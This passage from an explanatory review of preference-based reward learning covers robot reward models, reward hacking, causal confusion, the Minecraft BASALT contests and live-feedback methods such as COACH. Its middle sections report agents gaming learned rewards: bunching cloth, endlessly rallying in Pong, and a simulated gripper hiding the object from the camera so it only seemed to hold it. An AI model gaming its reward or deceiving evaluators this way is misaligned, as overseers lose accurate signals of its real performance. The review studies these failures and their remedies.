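*Robometer* reports tests of its model in six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions. The model's rankings of attempts correlated with the correct order 14% better on average than earlier models' rankings, and it was 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. In several robot-learning applications, policies trained with its help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. But because the comparisons come from task progress and matching instructions, they contain little information about which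 of two successful folds a person would prefer.

*VLP*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, also trains a general judge on comparisons, using three kinds of preference that depend on the written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) trains models to give scores instead, and tests 22 models on videos of real robots with labels that people had checked. Its own 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. Even the leading general-purpose models were much less accurate on some robots and scenes than on others, so a model with good average accuracy may still judge a new robot poorly.

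### What is left for people to judge

When the goal is visible on camera and can be described in a sentence, a machine can supply every label. Wu and colleagues used 720 machine comparisons to train a physical robot arm to open a drawer, 660 to open a window and 500 to push a ball. They report that training converged but give no success rates. Someone had to put the drawer back by hand after each attempt, about 360 times over more than five hours. A person could have answered the 720 comparisons in about an hour, so the machine judge removed only a small part of the human work.

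Human labels are still needed when a person wants something the written goal leaves out, such as a gentler movement. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a compromise in which a person labels a handful of clips and a program extends those labels to similar videos. This can reproduce a personal preference only if the video model represents the difference the person cares about.

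People also need to check the machine's labels, including the confident ones, because a filter like ROVED's never sends confident labels to a better judge. If about 90% of the labels are correct, checking a random sample of 140 would measure accuracy to within about five percentage points. That would take a person roughly 11 minutes, but they would need to repeat it as the agent improves and the differences between clips become smaller.

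## How agents exploit a learned reward

A reward model can mislead an agent even when every label is correct. The labels cover behaviour that the agent has already shown, and training then pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores highest, which may be something nobody has judged. If the predicted reward there is too high, the agent learns to collect it. This is reward hacking with a learned reward. (Programmed rewards have the same weakness, as the two-legged robot's one-legged walk showed.)

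### How high accuracy can hide a bad reward

Suppose the recordings of the cloth-folding arm contain four kinds of clip:

| Behaviour | Share of clips | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neat fold | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| Crooked fold | 30% | 5 | 5 |
| No fold | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| Cloth bunched under the gripper | 1% | 0 | 12 |

Only the last prediction is wrong. In a test on random pairs of clips, fewer than 2% of the pairs include a bunched cloth, so the model ranks over 98% of the pairs correctly. Its average error is 0.12 points per clip. But an agent that maximises the predicted reward will bunch the cloth every time and earn no actual reward, and the model's average error on that agent's behaviour is 12 points. If bunched cloths were ten times rarer in the recordings, the model's accuracy would rise to 99.8% and the agent would still bunch the cloth.

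A limit on the largest prediction error protects the agent. If no prediction were off by more than 1 point, the behaviour with the highest predicted reward could be at most 2 points worse than the best one. A test on recorded clips measures the average error, so it can miss large errors on behaviour that is rare in the recordings.

A reward model can also predict labels badly and still train a good agent. In Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found that the model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, because the model couldn't separate clips that differed by a single point. It had learned that crashes are costly, however, and the agent played well. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to the lowest possible value, yet these were two of the games where agents exploited the reward model most. (A good fit is easier in these games because many of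 the pairs are ties.)

### When the labels stop

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably contained little evidence about winning.

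Ibarz and colleagues collected labels throughout training, then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game. They trained a new agent on the frozen model for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than normally trained agents in any game, although a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

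Part of the problem is timing. The learned rewards matched the score less closely over short stretches of play, and Ibarz and colleagues note that an agent can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if the model rewards the agent for approaching a treasure instead of picking it up, the agent could keep approaching it without ever picking it up.

In these experiments a program gave the labels, so they agreed with the true reward. Human labellers can reward the wrong thing, as when those judging Pong valued hitting the ball over scoring. What they see can also mislead them. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the method describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object. More labels from the same camera view would have reinforced this behaviour.

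### Features that merely accompany success

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what they call causal confusion, in which a reward model gives reward for a feature that accompanies success but doesn't cause it.

The researchers started with an expert policy and made it act at random on between 0% and 100% of its steps, which gave recordings of widely varying quality. A scripted teacher compared every pair of recordings, producing 780 labels from 40 recordings, 7,140 from 120, and 52,326 from 324. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, then trained a new agent on the model's predicted rewards for a million steps.

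The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on three simulated tasks, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs of new recordings.

| Task | 780 labels | 7,140 labels | 52,326 labels | True reward | Accuracy, 52,326 labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach a target with a two-joint arm | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% | 96.6% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% | 97.6% |
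| Scratch a person's itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% | 92.8% |

More labels clearly helped only in the feeding task, and even there the agent did much worse than one trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, the average true return fell from −13 with 780 labels to −43 with 52,326. A person would need about 70 hours to provide that many labels at the pace Ibarz and colleagues assumed for short clips.

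The reward models gave the failing agents higher scores than agents trained on the true reward, so weak reinforcement learning can't explain these failures. The reaching agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the recordings, faster arms had earned slightly more reward on average, so the reward model gave slightly higher scores for speed. This had little effect at the recorded speeds, but the agent learned to spin much faster, which earned it far more predicted reward than reaching the target.

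In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, where moving it forward always brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the forward movement, so the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching agent. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Scratching improved only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. In a separate feeding test, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model lacked necessary information about what had happened to the food. An agent with the same limited inputs still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on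 the true reward.

Wrong labels made the problem worse, even though the reward models still tested well. With a noisy teacher that gave fewer than 3% wrong labels, the agents did much worse. One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

The "cheetah" robot was an exception. With 7,140 or more labels, its learned reward roughly matched the true one. Tien and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the task, where the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Success on the popular running benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method will do on harder tasks.

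### Training a second agent on the same reward

Most experiments judge a reward model by the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the reward model and trained new agents on it. They collected 2,000 scripted labels for the cheetah while the original agent trained, and varied the length of that training from 1 million to 8 million steps.

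With the same number of labels, longer practice improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the labels contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new agent starts out behaving badly, so it gets poor guidance. This fits the better result Tien and colleagues got on the same robot, since their recordings ranged from expert to random.

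Someone who only wants the trained policy can discard the reward model, but the weakness matters if they want to reuse the reward, for example with a better learning algorithm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports more encouraging results for a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. New agents trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. However, performance in the glucose task got worse when training ran much longer than it had in the correction phase.

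A good policy also doesn't prove that the learned reward is right. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on the true rewards in a small grid world. When they added a second goal, the model's predictions became very different from the true reward, yet agents trained on the predicted reward earned almost the same return as agents trained on the true one. In another variation, the model's predictions would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

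### Collecting labels throughout training

If the agent finds a loophole while people are still labelling, clips of the new behaviour soon appear among those they are asked to judge, and they can reject them. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labels kept arriving, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels.

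Labelling during training is the best-supported remedy, but it has two limits. In a preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues, the agent still performed poorly after 50 rounds of new labels on the latest agent's behaviour, although the reward model's test error was very low. Labelling during training also mainly corrects the loopholes that the current agent finds. McKinney and colleagues' reward models received labels throughout the original agent's training but still failed with new agents.

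### Averaging reward models and penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Averaging several reward models can reduce false rewards in states without labels. Suppose known good behaviour earns 5 points, and one of five models wrongly predicts 10 for an unfamiliar state while the other four predict 0. The average is 2, so the agent prefers the known good behaviour.

McKinney and colleagues tested this in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent had to stay in one of them. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so the learned reward there was mostly guesswork. With a single reward model, many new agents did much worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. With five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents did about equally well with one model or five, so testing only them would not show the benefit of using five.

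The evidence on averaging doesn't extend to harder tasks. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, so their experiments don't show whether averaging several would have prevented the collapses in Atari. Averaging also can't help if all the models learn the same false pattern from the same labels, as they might with the spoon.

Another idea is to penalise the agent for leaving familiar territory:

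total reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated distance from the labelled behaviour

Tien and colleagues estimated the distance with a second network, trained in advance to distinguish the labelled recordings from an agent's behaviour. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 10, but none helped. The agents did even worse because they learned to exploit the second network as well. That network stayed fixed while the agent changed, and Tien and colleagues still expect that other versions of the idea could work.

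### Asking people for reasons

If the preferred clip always shows a large red cube and the other a small blue one, the reward model can't learn from the labels whether the person cares about size or colour. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to the label, such as "the cube is larger".

Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each clip, reason and task description as a vector. The reward for a clip is the dot product of its vector with the task's. The program splits the clip's vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder, and so splits the reward in two. It then trains the network so that:

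- the reward from the first part predicts the person's choice
- the reward from the remainder is about the same for both clips.

For example, suppose the reason points along the first of two axes and the task vector is (1, 1). If the preferred clip is (3, 4) and the other is (1, 1), the preferred clip scores 5 points higher, with 3 of those points coming from the second axis, which might represent colour. ReCouPLe uses only the other 2 points to account for the choice, and adds a penalty of 3² = 9 for the 3-point difference. Training therefore brings the clips' second coordinates closer together.

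In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training and always blue in the test. An ordinary reward model ranked 54% of the test pairs correctly, or 60% if it also trained on a second task in which the larger cube was blue. ReCouPLe, trained on the same two tasks, reached 82%. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the labels came with reasons. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised ReCouPLe's accuracy to 91%, while ordinary reward models gained little from extra labels.

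The advantage was less consistent with four training tasks. ReCouPLe did better than the ordinary model at picking up the cube (77% against 71%) but worse at pulling it (86% against 91%). A program supplied all the labels and reasons, and in the main test it always gave the true reason, whereas people may give vague or mistaken reasons, or explain a choice after making it on instinct.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict both people's preferences and their reasons. For each of 350 pairs of paths by a simulated off-road robot, people recorded which path they preferred and reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The researchers also tried a penalty, which takes no human time, on predicted rewards that are large or change abruptly from step to step.

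The agents trained on a programmed task reward plus a learned reward. The table shows the results for the higher of two weights on the learned reward. The last column shows how often three people preferred the agent's path in blind comparisons.

| Reward model trained with | Successful attempts | Preferred in blind comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comparisons only | 65% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68% | 67% |
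| Comparisons and penalty | 82% | 82% |
| All three | 73% | 80% |

Reasons made people like the paths much more, but the penalty alone did at least as well. At the lower weight, combining reasons with the penalty gave the highest success rate, 78% compared with 75% for the penalty alone. Some of the benefit of reasons may therefore come from keeping the reward model's predictions moderate, which a penalty can do without extra feedback from people. However, a penalty contains no information about whether size or colour matters, and Nayak and colleagues did not test their reward models on a change like the swapped cubes.

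## Tasks without a programmed score: open-ended games and physical robots

Every task in the previous section had a true reward, so researchers could tell when agents were exploiting a reward model. A task like setting a table nicely has no such reward, so people have to judge the robot's finished behaviour, and they usually supply the training feedback too.

### Marking progress in a simulated playroom

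DeepMind built a simulated house in which one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions in ordinary language, and another, the solver, responds. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate human solvers. People then played with it as setters, and annotators watched the recordings and marked where the agent made progress or a mistake. When a setter asked for a tissue roll to be put on the bathtub, for example, picking up the roll counted as progress and dropping it on the floor as a mistake.

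Annotators made about 14 marks per five-minute episode, for a total of 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes. The episodes add up to roughly 30,000 hours of recordings, though the interface let annotators skim. Most episodes had a single annotator.

Abramson and colleagues compared two moments in the same episode rather than two separate episodes. Episodes with different rooms, instructions and conversations have too little in common to compare well, and giving them the same starting point would not help much because long interactions soon diverge.

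Their network takes in everything the agent has seen and heard up to time t and outputs a utility, U(t). If an annotator marked progress between two moments, the program records a preference for the later one. If she marked a mistake, it records a preference for the earlier one. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies as usual, with utilities in place of total rewards. The program ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility:

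reward = U(t + 1) − U(t)

As with potential shaping, dropping the roll cancels the reward for picking it up, so the agent can't gain reward by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. The human labels in Pong gave no such protection, and even here it is incomplete because the utility depends on the whole history and may not return to exactly the same value.

During practice, the program replayed a setter's recorded words and movements while the agent acted freely. This meant nobody had to be present, but the replayed setter couldn't answer questions or react to mistakes.

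In live sessions, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful. This was 93% of the rate for human solvers and significantly higher than for the agent trained by imitation alone. On tasks that required putting one object next to another, the new agent succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent. It also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

Abramson and colleagues trained another agent on programmed rewards for six simple skills, such as lifting and counting objects. It performed well on those skills but poorly in situations taken from sessions with people. This is direct evidence that the programmed rewards did not capture much of what people wanted.

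Repeating the process improved the agent further. For the instruction to build a tower, the team collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent and another 66,000 with the improved one. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people on this task.

The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving around and handling objects. Marking single moments may also make an agent short-sighted, so that it learns to avoid a necessary step that usually looks like a mistake.

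### Minecraft tasks that people judge

The BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 asked teams to train agents for four tasks in Minecraft, an open-ended building game:

- find a cave
- build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen next to a village house and fence in two animals of the same kind
- build a house in the style of the village without harming the village.

Each task came with a short description and recordings of people doing it, but no reward. Teams could use any method. Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and said which had done better. A rating system called TrueSkill converted their answers into scores, much as Elo does in chess.

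The organisers retrained the leading entries before naming the winners, using up to ten hours of human feedback per team. At the pace Ibarz and colleagues assumed, ten hours would yield 7,500 comparisons, or fewer than 1,900 per task.

None of the top teams in 2021 used any of this time, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The winners combined hand-written rules, an image classifier trained on 82,000 labelled pictures, and a network that imitated how people move around. The runners-up used only imitation.

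The third-placed team tried the 2018 Atari method but had no time to collect human comparisons, so it labelled clips automatically, ranking human play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted over 80% of these labels correctly on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. The team submitted the policy it had trained by imitation instead. The labels were probably too easy to predict, since a network can distinguish human play from a clumsy agent's without learning what a good waterfall looks like.

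In 2022, teams could start from VPT, a network that OpenAI had trained to imitate people in Minecraft videos. The table shows some of the average scores for the four tasks from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Entry | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Two human experts | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Scripts, object detectors and imitation | 0.73 |
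| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Improved imitation | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | – | −1.35 |

The two entries that learned from comparisons scored just below plain imitation, but the differences are too small to mean much. The contest is also a weak test of the method, because each team had only four days on a single graphics card to train for all four tasks, and KABasalt had to overcome software incompatibilities before reinforcement learning would work with VPT.

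The gap between the agents and people is much clearer. GoUp scored 1.05 more than the baseline, but the weaker human expert scored 1.44 more than GoUp. GoUp was the only listed team to score well above zero at building a house, and it used hand-coded sequences of actions to build the pillars, walls and doors.

Judging the agents took far more human time than any team could spend on training. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 273 hours of work by 65 crowd workers for 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each. The workers watched whole attempts, answered several other questions and explained their choices in writing. Even so, they called between 28% and 44% of the pairs a draw, depending on the task. The scores are relative to the other agents in the same contest, so they can't show how much agents improved from one year to the next.

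### Choosing one behaviour in a commercial game

A game studio may want a computer-controlled character to play in a particular style. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied a simple version of this problem in Bleeding Edge, a team game for the Xbox. At the start of a match, a player crosses an island to one of three pads that launch them into the main area. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose the same pad.

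They began with a network trained to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached one of the pads in 56% of attempts, while an agent acting at random never did. Further training on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each pad, raised the success rate to 89%. The agent still did not favor any one pad.

A program then ranked recorded attempts, placing those that reached the chosen pad first and those that reached another pad next. It broke ties in favor of shorter attempts. About 100 comparisons were enough to train a reward model that ranked over 90% of new pairs correctly. If Jelley and colleagues compared every attempt in a set with every other, as they describe, those 100 comparisons came from about 15 attempts.

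The reward model needed so few comparisons because it was built on top of the agent's own network, which had already learned to interpret the screen. A reward model that received random projections of the images instead did worse at every number of comparisons.

The agent then practised for about a day, making 9,600 attempts. It learned to reach the left pad consistently, even with the reward model trained on 100 comparisons, although more comparisons generally helped. When the goal was the right pad, it succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same practice. Of the earlier attempts that ended at the right pad, only 1% had begun on the right-hand side of the island, so an agent starting there almost never received the reward.

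Jelley and colleagues solved this by training the agent to imitate the 20% of recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest before letting it practise. The agent then learned to reach the right pad reliably.

### What changes with a physical robot

A simulator can restart a task at once, but after every fold by a physical robot, somebody has to lay out the cloth again. If folding takes 25 seconds, 9,600 attempts would take 67 hours, plus the time for resets, and would wear the motors and grippers. Resets also make attempts harder to compare. As Abramson and colleagues point out, it is difficult to return a physical scene to the same state, so two attempts may differ before the robot acts.

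On-policy learning discards each batch of attempts after using it, which is particularly wasteful on physical robots. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, by Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, rules out PPO, an on-policy method, for this reason. Researchers can instead start with a policy that already works some of the time, record a modest number of attempts and train the policy on the recordings.

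### Letting people name what they are judging

Torne and colleagues used a Franka robot arm with two cameras. They started with π0.5, the pretrained model that completed nearly all its tasks in LIBERO-PeRM, but mostly without following the user's preferences.

The researchers first collected demonstrations of mixed quality for most tasks. Annotators then watched full-length videos of two attempts side by side and compared them on several qualities, such as speed, hygiene and smoothness, rather than choosing the better attempt overall. The researchers fixed the list of qualities for some tasks and let the annotators write their own for others.

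Judging each criterion separately avoids some awkward choices. When the robot had to put toast on a plate, one attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. An annotator can easily say which attempt was cleaner and which placed the toast better, but would struggle to name an overall winner.

One reward model scores every quality, taking the video and the name of a quality as input and predicting a score for that quality. Training fits each quality's scores with the usual Bradley-Terry model.

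The policy learns by imitating all the recorded attempts, good and bad, rather than by trial and error. Each attempt's scores are written into its instruction, which might read "fold the shorts" followed by a speed of 1.2 and a smoothness of −0.5, measured in standard deviations from the average. After training, the user asks for high scores. The researchers can also run the new policy, collect comparisons on its attempts and repeat the process.

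The table compares this method, FPL, with imitation of the demonstrations and with a version that learned from single overall preferences. For every task except folding shorts, the single-preference version received about as many individual answers as FPL. Each method had about 20 trials per task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Attempts for comparison | Pairs compared for FPL | Imitation | Single preference | FPL |
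|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Set a table | 100 | 270 | 325 | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 148 | 128 | 295 | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 138 | 130 | 239 | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 0 | 400 | 250 | 33% | 19% | 81% |

FPL averaged 75%. The next best method, which imitated the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts, averaged 37%. The bowl task favours FPL, because a policy trained on one overall preference has no way to be told which of the three bowls to use. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 40%, which is still a large difference. (The figures for setting a table probably include partial credit, since 68% and 77% aren't possible with 20 pass-or-fail trials.)

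Naming several qualities also took less time per answer. Annotators gave about five answers for each pair of toast videos, working about 1.85 times as fast per answer as people who gave one overall preference per pair. The annotators' standards rose as the robot improved. For the shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment.

The evidence from people is limited because three of the authors worked on the robot experiments, including collecting preferences, and the team doesn't report how many people labelled. Separate qualities mattered less in one simulated task, where a robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order. FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts and single preferences in 79%, a difference well within the margin of error.

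*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses language differently. According to Torne and colleagues, its method learns to represent comparative remarks and robot trajectories in the same space, and uses the remarks to refine one overall reward.

### Tuning a robot policy on machine-made preferences

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, had a program produce the preferences. They started with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, and first trained it on demonstrations. The model then attempted each task many times, and the program scored every attempt on three things:

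- *Progress by stage.* A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping an object and moving it. A language model writes a cost function for each stage, based on the positions of key points in the scene. The score is exp(−total cost), so costs of 0.2 and 1.0 for two stages give 0.30.
- *The policy's own estimate.* This is the log-probability that the policy gives to the attempt, which favours whatever it already tends to do.
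- *Success.* A completed task earns a bonus.

The program pairs each of the best attempts with each of the worst, so five of each yield 25 pairs. A user who cares more about safety can have the language model write cost functions that penalise collisions.

GRAPE then trains the policy directly on the pairs, as CPL does. The policy scores an attempt by how much more likely the attempt has become since preference training began:

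S(attempt) = β × [log π(attempt) − log π₀(attempt)]

Here π₀ is the policy before preference training, and β sets how strongly the scores respond to changes in probability. Both scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula. The method is a version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which was developed for language models, applied to whole attempts. If the preferred attempt becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the scores differ by β × ln 4 ≈ 1.39β.

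In 300 physical trials covering 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time. The same model trained only on demonstrations reached 32.3%, and a version that compared individual steps instead of whole attempts reached 39.3%. On tasks like those in training, GRAPE's success rate was 67.5%, compared with 45% for demonstrations alone. (The abstract's improvements of 52% and 58% are relative, not percentage points.)

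GRAPE shows that a pretrained robot policy can learn from its failures without a separate reward network or human comparisons. It doesn't show how well the policy would follow a particular person's judgement, because no person provided feedback.

### Teaching a way to fold clothes

People fold clothes in different ways, and may find it easier to show their method than to describe it. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) used two small UFactory Lite6 arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three styles.

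The researchers collected demonstrations instead of comparisons. For each folding style, the robot received 60 demonstrations of the preferred way to fold and 60 of a way the user didn't want, some of which came from takeovers. The starting policy had already learned a third style from 100 demonstrations.

These were *diffusion policies*, which start with random numbers and remove noise step by step until a sequence of arm movements remains. Such a policy has no simple formula for the probability of an action, so the researchers instead measured how accurately it removed noise added to a demonstration. Training aims to make the policy more accurate than the starting policy on preferred demonstrations and less accurate on unwanted ones.

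They tested DPO, which compares demonstrations in pairs, and three variants. RPO gives more weight to pairs of similar-looking demonstrations. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each demonstration. Their own method, RKO, combines KTO's separate labels with RPO's weighting by similarity.

A complete fold in the right style scored 1, with partial credit for each correct pick and placement. Each method had ten trials per garment and style. The averages over all nine combinations were:

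| Method | Average score | Combinations where it did worse than imitation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation of preferred demonstrations | 0.56 | – |
| DPO | 0.55 | 4 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.61 | 2 of 9 |
| KTO | 0.66 | 1 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.69 | 0 of 9 |

Moletta and colleagues conclude that preference training consistently beats imitation, but DPO did not do so consistently. Scores also varied widely between trials, so the ranking of methods for any one combination of garment and style is uncertain. RKO's advantage over imitation is more convincing because it appears in all nine combinations.

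Part of this advantage may come from the 60 extra demonstrations, which plain imitation didn't use. Using them takes little extra work if they are left over from teaching another style. With only 20 preferred demonstrations of folding trousers, RKO did worst of all the methods, possibly because it had so few examples of each kind.

### What a pretrained policy saves

Training from nothing took thousands of labels in most of the earlier experiments, including 5,500 for an Atari game and about 25,000 for PEBBLE to open a drawer. Torne and colleagues compared at most 325 pairs per task, though each pair yielded several answers. Jelley and colleagues needed about 100 comparisons. These figures come from different tasks and can't be divided to give a saving, but there are good reasons for a large one:

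- A pretrained agent's first attempts are already worth comparing.
- The reward model can reuse what the agent's network has learned about images.
- The labels only have to select among things the agent can do, instead of guiding it through every step of learning them.

The evidence is clearest for the second reason, because Jelley and colleagues tested reward models with and without the pretrained network on the same comparisons. None of the physical robot experiments trained the same arm from scratch.

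Demonstrations may also account for much of the saving. In the simulated task with two objects, Torne and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on 300 demonstrations of mixed quality. Imitation gave a 4% success rate, and comparing 70 pairs raised it to 84%. These networks received exact positions instead of camera images, which made the task easier.

Even with pretraining, a few labels are not always enough. The playroom agent started from imitation and still used 5.1 million marks, because it had to follow almost any instruction a person might give. In Minecraft, VPT could already move around and explore, but the two teams that added human comparisons did no better than imitation. The Bleeding Edge agent had trouble with the right pad, although its reward model was accurate, because it rarely went there from half of its starting points. More comparisons of the same attempts would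 not have fixed this, because the agent needed examples of the missing behaviour, from its own practice or from a person.

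## Feedback given while the agent acts: approval, corrections and takeovers

A person can give feedback while watching the agent act, rather than by comparing recordings. They can signal approval or take the controls.

### Predicting a person's approval

In the simplest form of live feedback, a person presses one button for "good" and another for "bad". An agent could treat each press as a reward and maximise the total, but it might then learn to collect the same praise repeatedly, for example by gripping a corner of a cloth, letting go and gripping it again. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which agents learned such cycles.

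TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the problem by ignoring future praise. It trains a model to predict the feedback for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. This can still produce sensible long-term behaviour, because the person has the finished fold in mind when she praises the grip. But TAMER assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback throughout training.

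### Approval relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every group's dog took the passable route, which was safe but too long. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median rating for the dog's first step in that round was +24 if it had behaved badly before, −23.5 if it had behaved passably and −18 if it had behaved well.

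The researchers concluded that people judge an action against what the agent usually does, so their feedback approximates the action's advantage under the current policy. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour, but it matches the advantage only loosely. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet participants who saw this gave it negative ratings.

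Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback in place of the advantage in a policy-gradient update:

change in policy weights = step size × feedback × ∇ log π(action | state)

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

The difference from TAMER appears when praise fades. Suppose gripping a corner of the cloth is worth 5 points in the long run, pushing the cloth is worth 2 and knocking it off the table is worth 0. A person whose feedback equals the advantage would respond as follows:

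| What the arm usually does | What it does now | Feedback |
|---|---|---:|
| Knocks the cloth off | Pushes it | +2 |
| Pushes it | Grips a corner | +3 |
| Grips 80% of the time, pushes 20% | Grips a corner | +0.6 |

After the first two rows, TAMER predicts 2 for pushing and 3 for gripping, so the arm grips. If each new response moves the prediction halfway towards it, the +0.6 lowers the prediction for gripping to 1.8. This is below the 2 for pushing, so the person's praise for gripping makes the arm go back to pushing. She can correct this by scolding it for pushing, but she then has to teach the same lesson twice. With COACH and a step size of 1, the same +0.6 raises the probability of gripping from 80% to about 84%.

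MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and under TAMER it then drove forward.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including the time spent checking them. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked, and the robot received hand-made image features that picked out the two objects.

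If the feedback exactly equals the advantage, COACH is an ordinary policy-gradient method and converges to a local optimum. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a variant. A real trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it from the agent's actions.

### Slow reactions and shifting standards

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more decisions before the feedback arrived. TAMER spread each response over the actions in that period. COACH assigned the response to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that one. The right delay depends on the task and the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends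 COACH to deep networks, used a delay of just over a second.

The trainer could also choose how far back her praise applied. For ordinary feedback, the weight given to past actions halved about every half second. For a special reward of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

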